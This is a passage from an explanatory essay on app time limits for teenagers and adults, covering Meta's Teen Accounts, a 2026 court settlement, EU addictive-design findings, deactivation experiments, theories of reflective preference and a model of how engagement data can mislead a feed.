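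These results are good news for people who dislike interruptions, but they don't show that a company can profit from helping people use its app less. In the year-long experiment, interrupting people less benefited Facebook because they eventually visited more. A time limit that works as its user intends would keep use lower, so the company would have to make up for the lost use by keeping people who might have quit, or through goodwill.

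A long test could show whether that happens. But according to the school districts' brief, Instagram's team could not test Take a Break as a default for new teenage users at the time. Leadership saw such a feature as a "one-way door" because turning it off after launch would look bad. Meta rejected the default because it feared losing engagement, without finding out how much it would lose or whether the loss would last.

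## What changes when limits are set by default or required by law?

In September 2024, Instagram turned on Take a Break by default for teenagers, about two years after Volichenko's team had requested that default only for new 13-year-olds. The change was part of Teen Accounts, a set of restrictions that Meta applies automatically to users under 18. These accounts are private, limit who can send messages, and mute notifications from 10 p.m., according to New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025).

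A default largely solves the take-up problem, because teenagers no longer have to find the setting. But it doesn't make the reminder harder to ignore. Ortutay (2026), in *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, noted that a teenager who didn't want to take a break could swipe the notification away. TikTok's 60-minute prompt was also on by default, and it cut teenagers' use by only 1.4 percent. A court order can go further and remove the button that lets teenagers continue.

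### Why most teenagers keep the default

Meta says that 97 percent of teenagers under 16 stay within the Teen Accounts restrictions, according to WTOP's *Meta expands teen accounts to Facebook and Messenger* (2025). These users need a parent's consent to leave, so the high figure may not mean that they approve of the restrictions.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 teenagers want to drop the restrictions, but only three get permission because the others don't ask or their parents refuse. Then 97 percent keep the restrictions, although a majority wanted to drop them. The same 97 percent would result if only three teenagers objected and all of them got permission.

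Older teenagers would provide better evidence, because 16- and 17-year-olds could leave these accounts without asking anyone. Meta's 97 percent figure excludes them, and even a high figure for them would partly reflect inertia.

The figure also covers a whole package of settings. A 14-year-old may value a private account that keeps strangers away but swipe past every reminder to take a break. To learn whether teenagers endorse the reminder, Meta could ask a random group to choose whether to have it, with neither option preselected, and let them change their choice later without a parent's permission.

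### What Meta agreed to in 2026

The settlement that ended the Oakland trial replaced some of these soft limits with hard ones. It is a consent judgment, a court order whose terms the two sides negotiate, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed it on 26 August 2026. It covers teenagers on Instagram and Facebook in the 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories listed as parties in JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta denied the allegations.

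PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, describes the main terms on time in detail.

| Measure | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | After two hours on Instagram and Facebook combined | Access stops until midnight |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | Access stops |
| Pauses | After 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day | An interruption, after which the teenager can continue |
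| Notices | After 15 minutes of continuous use | A prominent message |
| Night-time notifications | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Push notifications off, except urgent ones about security |
| School-day notifications | 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays, mid-August to mid-June | Push notifications muted, except messages and security alerts |

Only a supervising parent can lift the daily limit or the night block. A parent who loosens the daily limit must choose whether the change lasts for that day, a week, 30 days or until somebody changes it back. This makes it easier to grant an exception for one evening without giving up the limit for good.

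Messaging and settings remain available during a lockout and don't count towards the two hours. The same goes for video and audio of at least 22 minutes, unless someone has padded them to reach that length. A teenager who has used up the two hours on Reels can therefore still watch a 25-minute documentary. The exemption makes sense if short videos are especially hard to stop watching, but it means the limit doesn't cap total time on Meta's apps.

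Other terms block some easy ways around the limit. When time runs out, Meta must not suggest that the teenager switch to its other app, open messaging or watch a long video. Time on accounts that the teenager has linked counts towards one allowance, and Meta must use device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to look for accounts that the teenager hasn't linked.

The judgment also covers teenagers who make many short visits a day, a pattern that Take a Break missed. The new pauses and daily limit are based on total use, so these visits count towards them.

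### When the changes begin, and who checks them

The agreement took effect on 27 August 2026. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and notices, and until late February 2027 to make the main product changes. Neither deadline had passed by early December, so nobody could yet measure the effect of the full set of limits.

An independent auditor will receive data on how well the pauses work, with separate results for teenagers who average at least 60 minutes a day and those who average at least 90. Meta can decide how to redesign the pauses, but to be presumed compliant, it must assess them, consider changes, and document what it changed or why it changed nothing. The auditor can also take concerns directly to the attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

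This improves on TikTok's test of its 60-minute prompt, in which TikTok counted press coverage, but not a fall in screen time, as a measure of success. Results for heavy users are especially useful because an average over all teenagers includes many who would never reach the first pause. But if the pause appears at 60 minutes for everyone, there is no natural comparison group. To find out how much it helps, Meta would need to randomly assign teenagers to different versions, or at least compare similar teenagers before and after the launch.

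Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) states that most of the terms will last ten years. According to PPC Land, however, the initial time limits run for five years, and the commitment extends to the full ten only if Meta's competitors adopt similar limits.

### How much could a two-hour limit do?

A daily limit directly affects only people who would otherwise exceed it. Here are the daily minutes that five imaginary teenagers spend on Instagram and Facebook.

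| | Before | With a two-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 30 |
| Ben | 60 | 60 |
| Chloe | 100 | 100 |
| Dev | 150 | 120 |
| Ella | 260 | 120 |
| Average | 120 | 86 |

Average use falls by 34 minutes, or 28 percent, although the limit doesn't change use for three of the five people. Ella accounts for more than four fifths of the reduction. If she has passed as an adult on Instagram, her use stays at 260 minutes and the average falls by only six minutes.

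The limit's success therefore depends heavily on age checks. The agreement requires that, within a year, commercially available methods wrongly classify as adults no more than 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds. Meta has more time and looser initial targets for its own methods. The relevant clause, quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF, 2026), excludes errors caused by users getting around the check. Those errors may matter most, since the heaviest users have the strongest reason to evade it.

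Ella may also move to another app. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people moved about half of the time they saved on restricted apps to other apps on the same phone. If Dev and Ella did the same with their combined 170 minutes, the group's average total screen time would fall by 17 minutes instead of 34. They might move more than half, because the adults in the experiment wanted to cut down and these teenagers may not.

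### Why the terms depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap

Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to accept similar rules, writing that when teenagers face restrictions on one app, "they simply move to another." Meta has an interest in limiting its competitors, but its argument is partly right.

The agreement tightens the limits if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat all adopt equivalent ones. They can do so through a binding commitment to the state, under a law that requires it, or voluntarily with an auditor's certificate. They must also accept comparable age checks and at least five years of audits. Any large new social media app popular with American teenagers would have to join too.

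Meta's night block would then run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and its daily limit would fall to one hour per app. The two-hour maximum across Meta's apps would remain, although the California Attorney General's summary describes the change as a drop to one hour. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose up to an hour a day, while one who splits their time evenly between Instagram and Facebook would lose nothing.

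About $5 billion of Meta's payments also depends on its competitors. Meta pays this part to a state only if its competitors adopt the limits there and the most profitable of them accept comparable payments. This gives attorneys general a strong reason to pursue the other companies. If the attorneys general succeeded, Meta would have to pay more and accept tighter limits, but it would no longer be the only company turning teenagers away after two hours.

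Platformer calls the arrangement a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, even though all would do better if they cooperated. If Instagram closes at midnight and YouTube doesn't, YouTube gains some of the teenagers who are still awake. The comparison assumes that the companies would prefer limits for everyone, which isn't obvious, since they would all sell fewer advertisements. A lawsuit can change their incentives by making it expensive to operate without limits.

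Fortune (2026) reported that TikTok and YouTube did not respond to requests for comment on the day of the announcement. The following month, TikTok accepted a two-hour limit and the same night block in its settlement with Alabama. That brings Alabama closer to the tighter rules, but YouTube and Snap would also have to accept equivalent terms there.

The settlement may benefit Meta. Swift and Dinzeo (2026) point out in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* that the deal could push Meta's competitors into the same restrictions while leaving its core recommendation business largely intact. Instagram can still rank what a teenager sees during their two hours much as before, apart from the option of an unpersonalised feed.

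### What the European Commission wants changed

European regulators have focused more on the design of the feed. The Digital Services Act, a European Union law, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take effective measures against them. In 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the law, preliminarily found that TikTok, Instagram and Facebook had failed to do this for the risks of addictive design. Its concerns included infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and covered adults as well as children.

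In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's time-management tools did not seem to help users control their use, because they were "easy to dismiss and introduce limited friction" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

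In July, the European Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Meta (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). This time it included the tools that Meta turns on by default for teenagers. It found that these were also easy to dismiss and did not meaningfully reduce use. If that is correct, Teen Accounts showed reminders to many more teenagers but did little to change what they did next.

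The Commission based both findings partly on the companies' internal data, which outside researchers rarely see. Its summaries give no figures for the tools' effects, so the findings are less precise than the 1.5-minute fall that followed TikTok's prompt, but they point in the same direction.

Parental controls did not satisfy the Commission either, because parents need time and skill to set them up. This criticism applies less to the main limits in the American judgment, because the two-hour limit stays on if a parent does nothing. The parent's time and skill matter only when a teenager has a good reason for an exception.

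The Commission wants both companies to introduce effective screen-time breaks and change the basic design of their apps. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time and adapt its recommender system. For Instagram and Facebook, it suggested turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and making the recommender system "less engagement-oriented."

Unlike a time limit, that last change would affect the ranking objective, but it would not be enough to make the feed serve reflective preferences. A company could put less weight on replies and more on posts from advertisers' favourite creators, or on the newest posts. The Commission's summary specifies what Meta should rely on less, but not what should replace it.

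According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. Meta has the right to inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing before any final decision. A company that loses can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put its maximum fine at about $11 billion.

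The action against TikTok was still at the preliminary stage in November 2026, when the Commission added a finding about harmful "rabbit holes" in TikTok's recommendations (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Commission has set out what it would like the companies to change, but it has not yet forced them to do so.

### What happened when China capped playing time

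China has more experience with compulsory limits, although the best-known evidence concerns video games. In November 2019, the government limited players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021, it cut this to one hour in the evening, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested whether the 2019 rules reduced heavy play. They compared play in the weeks before and after the rules took effect, using more than seven billion hours of play recorded automatically by games in China. If the limits had worked well, the share of accounts with very long hours should have fallen.

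Instead, an account became 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week. Zendle and colleagues don't treat this as a meaningful increase, because they had set the threshold in advance at a factor of two. An analysis of the 2021 rules did not change the overall conclusion.

This is a striking result for a national law with strict limits. It gives good reason to doubt that the rules transformed gaming as a whole, but it can't rule out a substantial effect on children. The records did not include players' ages, so the researchers had to look for the effect among adults and minors together. If, for example, minors accounted for a fifth of all heavy play and the law ended their share entirely, heavy play would fall by only 20 percent overall, and growth among adults could hide part of that drop.

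The study covers only part of the games industry, so enforcement may have been better elsewhere. A limit on minors works only if companies know which players are minors. A child using a parent's account can play past the limit, and the records will look as if an adult were playing.

The American judgment at least addresses this weakness by setting targets for age checks and requiring outside testing of companies' methods. Meta will also have estimated ages for its users, so evaluators could study teenagers separately. They would still need to track teenagers' use of other apps, because otherwise a teenager who moved from Instagram to YouTube would look like a success.

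### When people stay because others do

One argument for compulsory limits doesn't depend on present bias. Someone may use an app mainly because their friends are on it, and might be happy to leave if everyone else left too. An individual timer can't give them that choice because it limits only their own use.

In an experiment reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) first asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their account on an app for four weeks while others kept using it. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. By the usual standards of economics, this means the apps are worth a good deal to them.

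The researchers then asked about a choice in which other students at the same university would also deactivate their accounts. The average user, who would have to be paid to deactivate alone, was willing to pay $28 for everyone to leave TikTok together and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

The two answers are consistent. Suppose a teenager gains 3 units from going to bed instead of scrolling, but loses 5 units by missing what her friends are talking about online. If only she logs off, she is 2 units worse off, so she turns down an individual limit. If all her friends log off too, there is nothing to miss and she is 3 units better off.

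This complicates Mosseri's statement that most teenagers did not want Take a Break. Many may not have wanted to leave while their friends kept talking. Their choice not to turn on a personal reminder reveals little about whether they would support a limit for everyone.

The night block comes closer to such a shared limit, since it closes Instagram to teenagers across most of the country at the same local time. Messaging stays open after midnight, which makes the block easier to live with because teenagers can stop scrolling without losing touch with friends. But open messaging also preserves some of the pressure to stay awake. If the conversation moves to an app without a block, teenagers may feel they have to follow it there.

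The experiment doesn't show that teenagers want this particular limit, because it involved college students and a complete four-week break, which may be more or less appealing than losing access at midnight. The results are also averages, and some students would have been worse off without the apps even if everyone had left. A compulsory limit would apply to people like them too.

### Whose preference does a parent-held limit serve?

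EFF thinks time limits and scheduled pauses are useful tools that people of all ages should be able to set for themselves. It objects that Meta's new limits are "imposed, top-down" on teenagers. Some teenagers use social media for research or to organise campaigns, and some may have jobs that leave them free only when the apps are blocked. A two-hour limit applies to organising a protest as well as to idle scrolling.

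A parent can allow an exception, but teenagers have to give up some privacy to get one. They must link their account to their parent's account, which lets the parent see how long they spend on the apps, whom they are connected to and who is messaging them. The parent is also notified if they repeatedly search for content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These disclosures could help some families, but a teenager who fears a parent's reaction to their friends or sexuality may decide that an extra hour isn't worth the loss of privacy.

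Supervision also lets parents control settings that teenagers could otherwise choose themselves, including autoplay and the type of feed. EFF says that parents need the teenager's permission to tighten the restrictions, but PPC Land reports that under the time-limit terms, either the parent or the teenager can choose a stricter limit. If PPC Land is right, a teenager who wants to stop after one hour can set that limit without a parent's agreement.

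Fairplay's executive director, Josh Golin, told Ortutay that the settlement seemed too focused on giving parents tools, and that he was disappointed it did not turn off harmful recommendation algorithms by default. 5Rights' *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial* similarly argues that teenagers must choose the unpersonalised feed or turn off autoplay themselves, which leaves children and parents to manage risks that the company created.

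Béjar compared the arrangement to allowing someone two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day. The comparison goes too far, since much of what a teenager sees in two hours may be harmless or useful. But he is right that the limit doesn't improve what the teenager sees before it takes effect. The limit may slightly weaken Meta's reason to make the feed hard to leave, because the company can't gain more time from a teenager who has already reached the maximum. It can still gain up to 75 minutes from one who usually stops after 45.

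EFF and Fairplay might not approve of the same replacement. More choice would address EFF's main objection, while Fairplay wants protections that don't depend on a teenager or parent making the right choice. Experience with opt-in tools supports Fairplay on this point, since hardly anyone used Take a Break when Instagram made it optional. EFF has the better case on what the new limit can show about teenagers' wishes. If someone else sets a limit and only they can lift it, a teenager's compliance is not evidence that the teenager endorses it.

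A 17-year-old might decide, after careful thought, that three hours a day is right while she is running a school campaign, but the limit stays at two hours unless her parent agrees. The limit can also change if her parent reconsiders, even if she does not. It therefore follows the parent's judgment, within a default that state officials and Meta negotiated.

The limit may still be good for her. Parents routinely enforce bedtimes without claiming that their children want them. Some teenagers, like half of those in TikTok's focus groups, want a limit they can't ignore, and a parent who holds the passcode can provide one. The parent is then helping to carry out a decision the teenager shares, rather than overruling the teenager as in other cases. Instagram's records of a session that ends at two hours would look the same either way.

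Adults who want a strict limit get less from the settlement than teenagers, who get the strictest protection whether they want it or not. Meta told Ortutay that people over 18 can adopt versions of some of the new controls, such as daily time-limit reminders, but can't opt into the full set of teenage restrictions.

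## Is a self-set limit what the user wants on reflection?

Suppose Ruth, an adult, sets a limit that closes Instagram at midnight, then overrides it when midnight comes. Nobody made her do either. Anyone who concludes from the limit that on reflection she wants to use Instagram less, and treats the override as a lapse, needs a reason to favor the first choice over the second.

### Wanting one desire to win

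The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of such conflicts in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about what to do, such as watching another video, and desires about their desires. For Frankfurt, the most important desire of the second kind is the second-order volition, which means wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

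Frankfurt's example is an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. When he takes the drug anyway, he can describe what moved him as "a force other than his own" (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on.

If Ruth wants to act on her desire for sleep rather than her desire for videos, she resembles the unwilling addict, and a limit that holds helps her do so. Someone else may scroll for just as long and be content with doing so.

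Setting a limit is some evidence of a second-order volition, because the point of a limit is to stop a desire from taking effect. But a wanton, who has no view on which of his desires he should act on, could set one too. At noon, when he isn't thinking about videos, he wants a good night's sleep and turns the limit on. At midnight he wants videos and turns it off. Each time he acts on whichever desire is stronger.

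A second-order volition can also be too shallow to count as a reflective preference, which has to survive further thought. Ruth's only reason for wishing she weren't drawn to videos may be that her mother calls them a waste of time, and she might drop the wish after thinking about it for ten minutes.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein apply a similar idea to public policy. They defend arrangements that steer people without taking options away, provided these make people better off "as judged by themselves". Since people judge differently at different times, Thaler and Sunstein treat a choice as a mistake if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to reason and complete self-control. By that standard, Ruth's override is a failure of self-control,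 and a limit that was harder to lift would serve her better.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to this way of reasoning. They argue that behavioural economists remove the effects of error from people's choices and treat what is left as people's true preferences. This method assumes that each person contains an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They see no good psychological or philosophical grounds for believing that such an agent exists.

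Correcting Ruth's mistakes may not uncover a single preference. If she thinks she scrolls for 20 minutes a night but actually scrolls for two hours, learning this may well change her mind, and her new choice is more plausibly her own. But even if she knew every relevant fact, including exactly how tired she would be, and reasoned perfectly, the videos might still appeal to her more at midnight than at noon. How attractive something feels depends on the hour, her mood and what is in front of her, and she couldn't work out by reasoning alone which feeling to trust.

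Adding complete self-control to the list doesn't help much, because an economist who calls the scrolling a failure of control must already have decided that the noon plan was Ruth's true preference. If Ruth plans an early night and then stays up talking to her sister, she has also abandoned her plan, but few people would call that a failure of control. If Infante and colleagues are right, Ruth set a limit in one frame of mind and lifted it in another, and the override alone doesn't show that she made a mistake.

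Defenders of purified preferences have tried to avoid assuming an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes reasoning well from having attitudes that fit together, and argues that purification needs only the second. Ruth intends to be asleep by half past twelve, knows that scrolling will prevent it, and scrolls. We can see that her attitudes and conduct clash without imagining a second Ruth inside her. This seems right, but consistency alone doesn't favour putting the phone down over giving up the plan, since either would remove the clash.

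### Welfare without an inner agent

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, instead define welfare from choices alone. Roughly, option x is better for a person than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. This rule never overrules a choice, so it requires no theory about which choices reflect what the person really wants, but it leaves some options unranked.

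Ruth's case shows how much it can still settle. We can use the numbers from the first example of present bias, where each half-hour of videos brings her 6 units of pleasure and 10 of tiredness the next day, and she counts anything not immediate at half its value. The table shows the value of each option to her, compared with stopping at midnight.

| Option | Judged at noon | Judged at midnight |
|---|---|---|
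| Stop at midnight | 0 | 0 |
| Half an hour more | −2 | +1 |
| An hour more | −4 | −1 |
| Three hours more | −12 | −9 |

At midnight only the first half-hour is immediate, so she discounts the pleasure of the later ones. If she had to decide then for the whole night, she would choose half an hour. At noon she would choose to stop. Because these choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't rank either option above the other, and her override is neither a mistake nor a correction.

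But at both noon and midnight, she would rather stop at midnight than go on for an hour or three hours. Stopping is therefore better for her than either, by a standard that favors neither her noon nor her midnight preferences. She may still scroll for three hours, because at half past twelve the next half-hour has become immediate, so she compares 6 with 5 and carries on, and the same thing happens at one o'clock. A hard limit at half past twelve would spare her a night that she rejects at both noon and midnight. A limit at midnight would enforce her noon plan, although her choices don't settle whether she should scroll for the first half-hour.

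Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements of the rule, such as setting aside choices that people made because they misunderstood their options. If we set aside everything Ruth chooses late at night, the rule would favor her noon plan, but doing so requires independent evidence that she chooses badly when tired. Without that evidence, we would again be assuming that she has an inner rational agent.

In a review of the debate, Thoma (2020) asks how economists can respect people's own judgment when those people's choices depend on context in this way. For a platform, the modest answer is to offer limits of several strengths and let people choose among them. That respects their choices, but the limit they pick still doesn't measure what they want on reflection.

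### Other reasons for setting a limit

Even if a plan made at noon deserves more weight, people set limits for reasons that have little to do with wanting to use an app less. Many people disapprove of screen time, and turning on a limit is an easy way to feel they are dealing with it. If disapproval is the main cause, we would expect people to set tighter limits when a parent, partner or researcher can see those limits than when nobody can.

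Guilt is harder to classify. One person may feel guilty about scrolling because it crowds out something they care about, in which case the guilt reflects their own values. Another may have absorbed the idea that scrolling is shameful and feel guilty about evenings they enjoyed and don't regret. Both would set the same limit, but the second person might benefit more from feeling less guilty than from using Instagram less.

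People in a study may also set limits to please the researchers, but that is unlikely to be why so many Phone Dashboard users gave up money to keep the tool.

A self-set limit may reflect only a passing resolution. Someone who sleeps badly on Sunday might set a strict limit on Monday, mean it, and no longer care by Thursday. The limit may stay in place long afterward because nothing prompts the person to change it.

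### Not now, but next time

The browser tool HabitLab provides an unusual record of how resolutions weaken, because it let users choose how strict it should be and asked them again later. Kovacs and colleagues analysed logs from more than 8,000 users and found that they drifted towards easier settings. Among 1,240 long-term users, 73 percent were choosing no obstacle by their 200th visit. Yet when users were asked how soon they wanted to choose again, the most common answer was the next visit, even though they could have kept the easy setting without being asked each time.

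Present bias would produce this pattern, because users would keep rejecting an obstacle today while being willing to accept one tomorrow. If so, most of these users still had a reflective preference for using the sites less, which their choice of "no obstacle" didn't show.

Kovacs and colleagues also consider less flattering explanations. Asking for another prompt takes almost no effort and lets people keep thinking of themselves as cutting down. Others may have installed HabitLab to meet a deadline. Once the deadline passed, they had no reason to block anything, though they might want the tool again before the next one. For these users, the weaker setting was right because their preference had changed with their circumstances.

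These groups can't be told apart from the logs, but the logs do show that a single setting is a poor guide to what users want on reflection. A strict limit in the first week overstates how much restriction people will accept, and having no limit at the 200th visit may understate how much they want. These long-term users had also kept HabitLab installed, so this group probably excludes people who had firmly decided they didn't want its help.

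### What people think after a break

Someone who sets a limit on their Instagram use is guessing what life with less of it would be like. People who have already cut back can judge from experience, and in two large experiments researchers paid people to cut back.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users in 2018 and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The main experiment included the 61 percent who named less than $102. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of these users $102 to stay off Facebook until just after the midterm elections, while the control group deactivated for only one day.

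The second experiment ran before the 2020 US presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27 percent could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks, while the others could earn $25 by staying off it for one week. Meta's researchers took part, but the academics had the final say over the analysis. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects on mood, and *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports participants' later use of the platforms.

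| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of break | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Control group's break | 1 day | 1 week | 1 week |
| Gain in well-being or mood (standard deviations) | 0.09 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Later use, compared with control group | −23% (self-reported) | −23% (recorded by Meta) | −15% (recorded by Meta) |

The gains in well-being are small. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions about mood, the 2020 result is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram effect did not meet the study's threshold for significance after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. It also combines the Facebook studies and estimates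 a gain of 0.05 standard deviations.

The participants themselves judged the break much more favourably, with about 80 percent of those who left Facebook for four weeks in 2018 saying it had been at least somewhat good for them. The control group also leaned that way after a single day off, although its most common answer was neutral, so part of the approval may come from a general belief that breaks are healthy. Courtesy towards the researchers probably explains little of it. Most participants thought the researchers had no agenda or weren't sure whether they had one, and the results were similar among those who suspected them of wanting to show that Facebook is bad for people.

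The 2018 figure for later use was shaky, even though what people did next might seem more reliable than what they said. Among iPhone users who copied the number from their phone's settings, use fell by only 8 percent, too little to distinguish from no change. The 2020 experiment largely removes this doubt, because Meta's own records show lower use from the end of the payments until late December.

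Lower use still doesn't prove that people had reconsidered. If using Facebook is partly a habit, four weeks away will weaken the habit whether or not the person is glad of it. The 2018 study has some evidence that people also learned something. Participants said how much money they would need to stay away for a second four weeks, first just after hearing whether they would be paid to leave for the initial four, and again when those were over. Compared with the control group, those who had taken the break lowered their price by up to 14 percent. If they had foreseen how the break would affect them, their price should not have changed.

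After a month without Facebook, people asked for about a seventh less to give it up for another month, but they still wanted substantial sums. Yet 80 percent said the break was good for them, and Allcott and colleagues say it is unclear whether the survey answers or the prices better measure welfare. The prices have their own faults, since the $102 offer seems to have influenced what people asked for, and some who had found four weeks manageable dreaded eight.

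The researchers also leave open whether a valuation from before or after the break should count for more. A break changes people as well as informing them. Someone who has lost the habit of checking Facebook judges it with different tastes, much as Ruth does at noon, and might have judged it differently again after a month of heavy use. Later approval is more persuasive when people can say what they learned. One participant learned something by going back to reading books and playing the piano, and another by feeling cut off from people they liked.

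### A number of minutes and the content behind it

The 2020 experiment also gives a reason to doubt that time is the main thing people want to change. People who left Instagram spent about as long on their phones as before because they used other apps instead, and those who left Facebook spent about three quarters of the time they saved on other apps. Allcott and colleagues infer that any improvement in mood came mostly from using something other than Facebook or Instagram, and much less from being offline.

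A time limit doesn't show whether a user wants less time on a feed or different content. Suppose three people each spend an hour a day on a feed that is two thirds quarrels and one third bicycle repair, and each sets a limit of 30 minutes. The first wants less of everything. The second wants the same 20 minutes of repair lessons without the quarrels, and allows a little extra time for scrolling past them. The third would happily watch repair lessons for an hour, and set the limit only because the feed keeps showing quarrels. If the quarrels stopped appearing, the third person would remove the limit, but the first would keep it.

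All three have given the platform the same information, "30 minutes", because a timer records only a duration. A recommender system that treated this as an instruction might show each of them half an hour of the same mixture, which only the first would endorse. It could also mistakenly treat the last person's limit as a sign that they dislike the app, and show them less of everything, including repair lessons.

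Some participants in the 2018 study made distinctions like these themselves. In follow-up interviews, some said they avoided the news feed and looked only at their Facebook groups. Others had deleted the app from their phones and used the site only on a computer. Both changes probably cut their time on Facebook, but the first group was deciding what to look at, while the second was deciding when and where to use the site.

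### When a limit is good evidence

A limit is a better sign of a reflective preference if the person would choose it again in other moods. A platform could test this by asking users to reconsider their limit at random times, including a weekday lunchtime and a Saturday night, with no option preselected. If Ruth picked the same limit every time, her choices would no longer conflict. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would then rank the limit above the alternatives she turned down, so respecting it would not require assuming that she has an inner rational agent.

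Before she sets a limit, the user should also see how long she has spent on the app, understand what the limit will block, and have other remedies available, such as a way to remove quarrels from her feed. If a timer is the only option, she may choose it even though she would prefer a different remedy. She should make the choice in private so that she isn't trying to impress a parent or a researcher.

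What she thinks afterwards is also evidence, both about nights when the limit held and about nights when she overrode it. If she is glad that she stayed up for a call with a friend, the limit was wrong that night, however firmly she had set it. It is better to ask her a few days later than at breakfast, when the pleasure is over and the tiredness is at its worst. Her judgment at breakfast is biased against scrolling, just as her judgment at midnight is biased in favour of it.

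Few published figures come close to showing whether users want their limits on reflection. Instagram's retention figure for Take a Break, for instance, doesn't show whether teenagers were glad of the interruptions. The 2018 Facebook study is a more useful model because it recorded people's opinions of Facebook before the break and their views of the break afterwards. Those who had a higher opinion of Facebook at the start were less likely to say that leaving had done them good, which suggests that people have some idea in advance of what they will endorse later. A platform could run the same check on its timers by testing whether the users who choose the tightest limits are also the most pleased, a week later, that the limits held.

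## Why can engagement data mislead a system about what users want?

Kleinberg and colleagues show that a platform that observes only what its users do can make them worse off, even if its only aim is to make them happy. Feeds that people regret scrolling through can therefore arise without an advertising motive.

### A user with two decision-makers

In their model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time. System 2, the reflective part of the user, looks ahead, while system 1, the impulsive part, reacts only to the item on the screen. Each item has a separate value for each system.

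If an item appeals to system 1, the user automatically moves on to the next one, even if system 2 would rather leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time system 1 will waste. The labels come from psychology, but the model doesn't depend on any psychological theory of two systems.

The outcome depends on four quantities:

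- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested in more.
- p is the probability that an item carries the user on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", as with potato chips.

On average, a visit then has these results:

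gain to system 2 = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

items seen = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that system 2 wants. The second covers the part after system 2 wants to stop, when the user loses W on each item and gains nothing. If the expected gain is negative, the user doesn't open the app.

Suppose someone opens an app only to see a friend's holiday photos, so q is zero. Seeing the photos is worth 5 units more to them than anything else they could be doing, and each further item leaves them a net 0.5 units worse off.

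| Chance of being carried on (p) | Items seen | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0 (would be 20) | 0 (would be −4.5) |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the visit five times as long but removes nearly nine tenths of its value. At 0.95 the visit would do more harm than good, so the user stays away.

### Why an A/B test can't tell the difference

Companies usually judge a change to the feed with an A/B test, which shows each version to a randomly chosen group of users and compares the groups' behaviour. Suppose users in the example start with p at 0.5, so they see two items and gain 4.5. The company tests two changes. The first adds items that people are glad to find, which raises q from 0 to 0.5. The second adds items that are harder to scroll away from, which raises p to two thirds.

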